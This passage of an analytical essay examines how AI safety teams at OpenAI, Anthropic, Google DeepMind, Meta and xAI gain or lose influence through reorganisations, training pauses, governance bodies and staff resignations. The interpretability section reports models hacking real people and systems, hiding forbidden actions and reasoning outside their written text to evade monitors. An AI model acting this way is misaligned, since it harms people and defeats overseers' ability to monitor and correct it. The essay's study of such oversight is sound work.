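| August: two-week training pause, with the largest run on hold | Both of the above | None |
| 20 September to 1 October: pause for the most capable models | An agent reaching the internet | None |

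OpenAI published these decisions in the company's name, but its rules give a general idea of who was probably involved. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. So the leadership had the formal power to slow Astra, and neither Preparedness nor any other team could have done it alone.

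OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much influence the advisory group has. If it recommended the slowdown and the leaders agreed reluctantly, the group has real influence. If Altman already wanted to slow down after an embarrassing breach, the group's analysis may have served mainly to explain his choice. A record of recommendations that the leaders rejected would help most, because a group whose advice is always accepted may be avoiding contentious issues.

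OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a more regular process. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. This seems a sensible measure after the delay in September.

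Employees also need a little less courage to speak up under this process. Any of them can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. But the group consists of company leaders, and according to 日本時事新聞's summary, it can examine decisions at each stage but apparently doesn't have to. The board committee is the only part of the process outside management, and it oversees decisions after others have made them.

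Only one of the four decisions, the slowdown of Astra, began with analysis alone, but it came a month after the Hugging Face breach. Earlier that week an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The test results therefore reached managers who were already worried. Woods's account of NASA suggests that such attention fades, so the reviews of 2027 and 2028 will be a harder test than those of 2026.

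### Do the reorganisations follow the money?

All five reorganisations of OpenAI's safety teams happened around the time of important commercial events, a pattern critics often point out, but other things were happening at those times too.

| Reorganisation | Commercial event nearby | Other event nearby |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024: end of Superalignment | Launch of GPT-4o | Both leaders had resigned |
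| October 2024: end of AGI Readiness | A $6.6 billion funding round | Its leader had resigned |
| Early 2026: end of Mission Alignment | A $110 billion funding round | Its leader took another post |
| July 2026: merger of safety and research | Preparations for a share listing | The Hugging Face incident, and the exit of the head of safety |
| Late July 2026: change to Preparedness | The same preparations | The merger three weeks earlier |

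The timing of OpenAI's five reorganisations is weak evidence that money drove them, because the company is almost always launching something or raising money. If it had eight big commercial events a year on random dates, 77% of reorganisations would fall within 30 days of one by chance alone, and all five would do so about a quarter of the time.

OpenAI's preparations to sell shares could have given it reasons both for and against the 2026 change to its Preparedness team. A company preparing to list has a reason to look lean. TNW reports that Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the main ChatGPT business, and that OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora. But moving the Preparedness staff without dismissing anyone would save very little, and investors who had just read about the Hugging Face breach might have preferred to see a large and visible risk team. A memo explaining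 the change, written before the press asked about it, would be better evidence of OpenAI's motive than the timing.

Changes of leader fit the record better. Superalignment and AGI Readiness ended when their leaders left, Mission Alignment ended when Achiam took another title, and Preparedness was reorganized when Scandinaro moved to a new subject. OpenAI seems to have built these teams around particular people and to have had no strong reason to replace them. Shell, by contrast, replaced Wack. OpenAI may still have put products first, because a leader may leave after the team has already lost its influence. By Leike's account, this happened to Superalignment, which ran short of chips months before it ended.

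## How have such teams fared at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

OpenAI's teams tended to end when their leaders left. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has kept the same top leaders, and its main safety research teams have kept their names since 2024. It publishes a good deal about how it organises this work. Much less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI.

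### Anthropic's teams

Anthropic's *Research* page lists seven teams. Five of them study risks or look ahead.

| Team | Task |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Train Claude, the company's AI model, to be helpful, honest and harmless, and test whether it is |
| Frontier Red Team | Find out what the most capable models can do, for example in hacking |
| Interpretability | Study how models work internally |
| Societal Impacts | Study how Claude changes the way people think, work and treat one another |
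| Economics | Study AI's effects on individuals, firms and economies |

In March 2026 Anthropic moved its Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economics teams into a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder. It said the institute was also starting a group to forecast AI progress, which would be a conventional foresight team. Reporting to a co-founder who has no product to sell should protect these teams from launch deadlines. They also work for people outside the company. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the team turns technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. An outside audience may have helped Shell's planners survive, but it does not give a team a say over launches.

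Anthropic's Societal Impacts team claims a more direct effect. *Societal Impacts* says the team's findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new tests and product improvements. The team asked nearly 81,000 users what they wanted from AI and what they feared, but identifying a product that changed because of the survey is harder than documenting the survey itself.

Alignment staff are the most involved in building the product. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists their jobs as designing the character that Claude presents to users and checking that the model stays honest and harmless. They therefore know the model well but are partly checking their own work.

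### Who can hold back a model

A "responsible scaling officer" oversees Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was first published in September 2023. Under the version in force in 2025, the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, became the responsible scaling officer in October 2024. He is senior enough to be heard, but because he rules on safety while leading science, he has the same conflict as OpenAI's vice president of research and safety.

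The policy has changed a lot. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that version 3 dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary and lists three further versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July. Such frequent changes may mean that staff are learning quickly, or that Anthropic is relaxing the rules to suit its next model. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of each version, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

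Anthropic's risk staff can cite two other documents as evidence of their work. *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, includes a review before the company starts using a model internally. Anthropic also publishes safety goals with deadlines. In February it set a goal of finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. A team with such a target can show managers what it achieved, which is unusual in safety work, though the company both chose the target and judged the result.

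Anyone who thinks that the company has broken the policy can use a separate procedure for reporting it, which includes protection against retaliation.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

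Just before the share sale, the trust's appointees did not hold a majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October. The trust had the right to fill four, but one was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, the chief executive, was one of the shareholder directors and could break a tie, so his side would have won a vote that split along those lines. The trust could have changed this by filling the vacant seat.

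Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust agreement is not public, so it is hard to say how much the trustees could do for a risk team whose advice managers had rejected. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year, which gives the trustees one regular chance to comment in public. A trustee who disagreed with a launch would still need the board to stop it.

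### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The delay was mainly meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights (the files a thief would need to run it) and make the model behave better.

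Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay and that Amodei was willing to postpone further. By contrast, most of OpenAI's pauses that year followed a breach. Anthropic also stopped before training, earlier than any launch review could have acted.

It is less clear whose influence the delay shows. Amodei wrote "we" and named no team. Somebody must have judged that security fell short of the new standard, and the security and alignment staff are the obvious candidates. But Amodei hardly needed persuading, having already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. The delay is good evidence that safety concerns changed a plan at Anthropic, but only weak evidence that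 a risk team could have changed it against the chief executive's wishes.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later run can presumably use better methods.

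Both could be right, because Amodei was describing what one company loses in a race and Lifland the effect on when the world gets dangerous AI. Neither figure measures the work the security staff needed the time for. If they finish protecting the weights before the new model exists, the six weeks may have been worthwhile even if nobody's capabilities are delayed.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to other work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a delay so publicly would invite a whistleblower. This is somewhat reassuring, but a plan dated before the decision would be better evidence. Outside evaluators could check this, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that some have started work at the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development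 inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence of how a single piece of news affected the price. But if the delay cost Anthropic little, it is also weaker evidence of what the company would do when safety is expensive.

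Amodei also announced an experiment that may matter more to the risk teams. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. This gives staff two weeks to examine each such model before researchers depend on it, without having to ask for the time. Lifland estimates that waiting this long for each model throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

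The fixed 14-day wait partly addresses an earlier criticism. After Anthropic made temporary changes to its pace in the late summer, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. The wait is predictable, and it will be verifiable if the outside evaluators can see when it begins and ends.

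### Why the interpretability team changed course

Anthropic's interpretability team used to have a very long horizon. It mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He said its priorities had shifted over the past year, so the change began well before the company listed its shares.

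The team's reasons mostly concern what the rest of the company needs. Safety staff have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less dependable because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A monitor that inspects the model's internal activity might catch what the text leaves out.

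Anthropic also has more misbehaviour to investigate. Its models have used hacking techniques on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such a case, investigators need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's later behaviour.

Researchers have struggled to explain fully how a model works, but they are making better progress in translating its internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this translation. The company now builds monitors for its deployed models on such tools, although Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

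This looks like both influence and a shorter horizon. Anthropic's monitors now depend on the team's methods, and a company would find it hard to close a team that explains why its product attacked somebody. Risk managers at the British bank called Saxon gained their position similarly, by building tools that other people used and staying on to interpret them. However, Lindsey mostly describes use of the team's methods. A training run stopped because of something an internal monitor found would be better evidence that the team changes decisions.

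The downside is that fewer people are working on a complete explanation of how models work, which safety staff may need when models become good enough to fool the current monitors. The team has kept some basic research on how models think and generalise, but it could easily lose that too, because there will always be another incident to investigate by the end of the month.

Commercial pressure is probably not the main cause. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers made nearly the same change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes their move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, with regular experiments to check their progress. They had already published disappointing results from one popular method for breaking models into parts. Two teams at rival companies may have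 reached the same conclusion from the evidence. But both companies also face the same competitive pressure, and a team that expects very powerful AI within a few years has little reason to start a ten-year project.

### What employees told Axios

Some of the people closest to the newest models at Anthropic and OpenAI are much less confident about safety than the companies' published plans suggest. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, because these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that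 executives would choose profit over safety, or thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

The sources are anonymous and "many" is imprecise, so the report cannot show what share of employees hold these views. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a journalist. Still, two dozen is about as many people as Ali and colleagues managed to interview across the whole industry.

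The article appeared on 24 November, six days before Amodei's announcement, but it did not cause the delay. Anthropic's spokesperson had already told Mills that pretraining would start later. Staff doubts may have contributed to the decision earlier, as one would hope if warnings were getting through. The fear that executives are out of touch suggests that some warnings are not reaching them.

One proposal in these debates is to keep future models for internal use only. A risk team's power to delay launches would then be useless, and the important decisions would be whether to train a model and what staff may use it for. Anthropic's review before internal use and its 14-day wait are both attempts to cover the stage before launch.

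### Google DeepMind relies on councils

Google DeepMind described two review bodies in 2025. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer co-chaired, checked projects against Google's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from very capable systems. Google also has a *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, under which staff test whether a model has reached a "critical capability level" at which it could help cause severe harm. If it has, they write a safety case, which a governance body must accept before general release.

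On paper, this is a real power to delay. Outsiders can't judge how much it matters without knowing how often a council has sent a model back. In at least one case, the public evidence came late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, some weeks before it published the model's safety results, explaining that the release was experimental. The staff may well have finished their tests before the release, but outsiders could not check this.

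Even a frank safety report would not show how much power the councils have. Suppose a company penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model would mention fewer of them, which would look like an improvement, but it might still take just as many. If the company published both results, outsiders would know that its staff were checking training closely and could report something embarrassing, but not whether a council had changed the launch.

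In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also made it harder for its staff to publish research, with a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. But its safety researchers still publish under their own names.

### Meta hands reviews to software

After Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023, it continued to review products for risks to privacy and society. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Product teams had needed approval from human reviewers before launching a feature. Under the new system, they would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated issues. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in the department that did the reviews.

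This is a third way to remove a team, besides absorbing it or closing it. The reviews continue, and may become more frequent, but fewer people have the standing to object. Software can apply a known rule more consistently than a tired reviewer, but it is much less likely to notice harms that no rule covers.

Meta has separate rules for its most capable models. Its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 commits it to stop developing a model that poses a "critical" risk it cannot reduce, and to hold back one that poses a "high" risk. An unnamed leadership team decides after hearing from researchers and reviewers. The reviewers' influence is impossible to judge without knowing who is on that team or whether anyone on it has safety as a main job.

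### xAI had few safety staff to lose

xAI, which merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, started later than the others and seems to have built a much smaller safety team. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the next month. Its risk framework, also from August 2025, relies heavily on scores in standard tests, such as how often a model lies under pressure. A test score gives staff a clear standard, but it covers only the harms that somebody has chosen to test for.

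Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. CNN reported that January that three members of xAI's safety team had left in the preceding weeks, including the head of product safety. xAI restricted the feature after governments in several countries objected. In February, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a dead organisation at the company. One bitter remark is weak evidence, and xAI may have hired replacements since. But the order of events suggests that government pressure secured restrictions that the company's own staff had not.

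### The four companies compared

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Several named teams | Named research teams and two councils in 2025 | Reviewers, with fewer staff since 2025 | A small team that lost three members by January 2026 |
| Who can hold back a model | The chief executive and the scaling officer, under the 2025 rules | A governance body | An unnamed leadership team | Unclear |
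| Known delay for safety reasons | Pretraining, November 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown before release |
| Main change since 2024 | Looser policy, new institute, 14-day wait | Responsible AI teams moved into the lab | Automated reviews | Departures and a merger |

Of the four companies, Anthropic has the best evidence that safety concerns change its plans. But it depends heavily on founders who happen to agree with their safety staff, and the trust that is supposed to act as a check on the founders had left a board seat empty. If the founders changed their minds, a risk team there could lose much of its influence, even if the research page still listed the same teams.

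The lack of reported delays at the other three companies is hard to interpret. Google's councils may have quietly sent back several models, or none, but its safety researchers regularly publish papers, so at least someone is doing the work. Meta and xAI provide less evidence, and silence from either could mean that a team is secure, that it is not allowed to talk, or that it hardly exists. It would help most if each company published the date its reviewers finished testing each model alongside the model's release date.

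## Do resignations and public warnings help the teams left behind?

The worried employees who spoke to Mills could keep arguing for change inside their companies or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman used the terms voice and exit for these two responses to an organisation that seems to be getting worse.

Hirschman noticed that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would also have complained the most. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. Its most demanding customers switched to lorries and the government covered its losses, so the railway had little reason to improve.

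Suppose three members of a ten-person safety team will object to a risky launch, four will support an objection once somebody else has made it, and three will stay silent. If the three objectors resign, the team loses 30% of its staff, but managers hear no objections because the four supporters won't object first.

Hirschman also made the opposite case, that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, provided those people are hard to replace. He described US officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them.

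Employees can reverse a company's decision by threatening to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days. A safety team is too small to make such a threat alone, and the company could release products without it. Once someone resigns, that person can no longer use the threat, and the colleagues who remain benefit only if the publicity changes what the company does or if managers want to avoid losing anyone else.

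### The exit agreements of 2024

Departing OpenAI employees used to risk losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to a May 2024 Vox report. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April, refused to sign. He had urged Altman to put more of the company's effort into safety, but he told The New York Times that little changed. He said the shares he risked by refusing made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

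Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the promise. Anthropic soon dropped similar clauses from its severance agreements.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to ban criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes failed. The four signatories still working at OpenAI stayed anonymous. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and it published its policy on raising concerns that October.

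Kokotajlo's departure had the clearest result of any, since later leavers such as Brundage could explain why they left without risking their shares. But this mostly helped people who were leaving. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported Kokotajlo's view that the company was increasingly sidelining staff who worked on AGI safety, and that its communications and lobbying staff had more say over what researchers could publish. He thought his former colleagues were "individually giving up".

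One departure can also lead to another. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, gave his departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team as reasons for leaving, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

The people who stayed at OpenAI may have gained one lasting benefit, the Safety and Security Committee. The company set it up in May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike resigned, and it still oversees safety decisions. Bad publicity probably sped up its creation, though OpenAI did not say so.

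### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT after two years of helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes her essay in The New York Times, in which she argued that users had given ChatGPT an "archive of human candor" about their health, relationships and careers. A company that sells advertising next to such conversations has a reason to keep people talking and to influence them in ways nobody can yet detect. She suggested charging business customers more to subsidise free access.

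OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News but had said earlier that it was looking for sustainable sources of revenue. It went ahead with ads, and there is no sign that her resignation affected the advertising.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same week. His letter listed his achievements there, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company now used and, more recently, internal transparency measures meant to help it live up to its values. He wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026) and that he planned to study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work but that he had not been its head of safety.

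Sharma named no decision that he wanted Anthropic to reverse, so the company had nothing specific to answer and his colleagues nothing specific to cite. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. His resignation did not prevent that change, and it probably did not cause it, since the company must have been preparing the change while he was still there.

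### A petition and a pretraining researcher

Staff can also speak publicly without leaving. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Eventually 1,171 people signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

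Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition from their official accounts, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report. Meta's chief scientist signed even though Mark Zuckerberg published an argument against the idea the same day. Most signatories, though, risked little by speaking out, because the petition contained no demands on their employers and many of their bosses had signed too.

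Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September and posted a thread saying that "Neither company is acting responsibly." He was not on a safety team. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that he left two months before he would have received his stock. Giving that up makes it harder to dismiss him as self-interested.

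*Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that people read Coxon's resignation posts more than 100 million times within days, and credits the posts with bringing three US senators together behind one bill. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026), and he kept his job.

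On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The same day, Altman promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Four days is little time to develop such plans, so both men were probably already working on them, and the July breach had given them reason to. Coxon may have affected the timing of these announcements more than their content.

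Even so, this is the best evidence that a resignation can help the people left behind. The safety teams lost nobody, and Coxon showed that people who build the models shared the teams' concerns. An executive may find that harder to dismiss than another warning from someone whose job is to look for risks.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and had been there for three and a half years. He had tried to make the company safer through its formal rules. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The framework slowed Astra in August.

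An OpenAI safety employee announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

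A company that learns from failures needs, almost by definition, some failures to learn from. Small risks also add up. If each of 12 launches had a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 46%. The size of each failure matters more, because a company can live with regular failures only if it can repair each one.

Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers and airlines learned many of their own rules from accidents, and they change their designs slowly enough for the rules to stay useful. OpenAI defends staged release on the grounds that some faults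 appear only when many people use a system, but this does not cover the Hugging Face breach, which came from a model OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That same week, it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1, another version of Astra, after the model failed the company's safety tests. Its November rules then added reviews at several stages of development, which is roughly the kind of planning Robinson wanted. But OpenAI had started on them before he published his essay, so the essay probably deserves little credit.

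When he left, his team lost someone who knew how a dozen launches had gone. If later safety reports become less frank, his leaving will have done harm that no article could make up for.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three other members of its safety staff. TechCrunch's report on Robinson did not connect the cases.

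OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but gave no details. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies.

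| Researcher | Some of their work | What the complaint seems to be | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident | The way he communicated with METR | This was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the work on safety cases | Access to an executive's email | The access was for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and she reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
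| Mikita Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor | Sharing material outside OpenAI | Senior people knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details first |

The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied leaking information about Astra to a news site, and said the article had damaged their own work. Balesni thinks OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. This fits the researchers' suspicion but does not prove it.

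Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the rules and the investigation's findings. A company that holds dangerous models has good reason to be strict about information, and opening an executive's email is serious if it was deliberate. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI had a strict written rule that its staff, including managers, had been applying loosely.

The effect on the remaining staff depends less on who is right. Korbak said he was given a reason in conversation but never in writing. Employees who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will probably avoid anything that looks similar, in this case talking to outside auditors. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak. Their account is hardly neutral, but it resembles what the researcher told Deng, Barocas and Vaughan about layoffs of AI ethics staff.

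OpenAI also lost useful people, including a leader of the safety-case work that had helped to set the scope of the September pause.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside auditors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with other safety organisations. OpenAI denied that it had abandoned its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The third request would be the easiest for OpenAI to grant, and the company could do so without conceding anything about the dismissals.

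### Are safety researchers leaving unusually fast?

The only usable count comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that about 16 were left after steady departures that year.

There is no matching figure for OpenAI's other researchers. But 14 departures from a group of 30 in eight months would be ordinary only if researchers in general were leaving at about 60% a year, which seems unlikely at a company that was growing quickly. At 15% a year, about three would have left. So the 2024 rate was probably unusual, if Kokotajlo's count is right. But he was a critic, gave round numbers and decided for himself who counted as safety staff.

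No comparable count exists for 2026. Tech Brew found at least four "top figures" publicly resigning from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within one week in February, but that category isn't limited to safety researchers. If the leading developers employed 500 safety researchers and 15% left each year, about three would leave every two weeks even if nothing were wrong, most of them quietly. The public resignations show what some departing employees think, but only the companies' staffing records could show whether safety staff leave at a higher rate than their colleagues.

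### Where the leavers go

| Destination | Example | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A rival developer | Leike, from OpenAI to Anthropic | He kept working on alignment, for a competitor |
| An outside institute | Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI | METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach |
| A forecasting group | Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project | It publishes forecasts, including Lifland's estimates of the effect of Anthropic's delay |
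| Government | Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 | The institute got early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but a new administration renamed and redirected it in 2025 |

METR is the most encouraging example for people still inside. OpenAI cannot reassign METR's staff, who can publish findings that an employee might have to keep private. But OpenAI decides how much they may see, and METR learns a lot from employees like Korbak. An outside institute therefore works best when capable people stay at the company and talk to it.

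People also move in the other direction, and someone who leaves one employer can strengthen a safety team at another. Before joining OpenAI's safety staff, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Balesni helped found the testing group Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The departure with by far the largest result led to the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues in late 2020 to start the company, citing concerns about how OpenAI was run. Within months, OpenAI hired Jan Leike to lead its alignment work, so that work continued after they left.

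Anthropic's founders gained the authority to decide when their own company would train a model, which none of OpenAI's safety teams had. They used that authority in November 2026. Anthropic also published its safety framework about three months before OpenAI published its own, which may have made it harder for OpenAI to go without one.

But Anthropic also became another competitor. *Pacing the Frontier* says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Anthropic now adds to that pressure on the others. Coxon accused Anthropic of the same racing he had seen at OpenAI. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic, so whether the exit made AI safer overall is a matter of judgement.

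Anthropic offers OpenAI's safety staff similar work at similar pay, which should make their threats to leave more believable and also makes leaving easier. In 2024, OpenAI let Leike go to Anthropic rather than give his team the computing power it had asked for.

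## Can law keep a risk team in place?

OpenAI could turn down its safety team's requests for chips, and Anthropic could drop a promise about training new models, because each company had written its own rules. When the law imposes a duty instead, a manager who wants to close the team must consider whether doing so is illegal, what an auditor will write and how large the fine might be. The company's lawyers also have a reason to support the team.

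### Older duties in Germany and at American banks

Since 1998, section 91 of the German Stock Corporation Act has required a company's management board to set up a monitoring system for early detection of developments that threaten the company's survival. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* presents this as a duty to have a strategic foresight system, and Rohrbeck and Kum consider it "difficult to enforce" because there is no transparent way to measure such a system. The duty is narrower than they suggest, because a finance department that watches the company's debts and largest customers may satisfy it without any foresight staff.

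Documentation is the easiest part of a risk system for judges and auditors to check. In 2007 a Munich court overturned a shareholder vote approving a management board's conduct because the board had not documented its early-warning system. The payments company Wirecard was under the same duty when it collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Germany then also required listed companies to have an "appropriate and effective" control and risk management system. The board is still in charge of that system, so the requirement offers little protection when the board itself is at fault.

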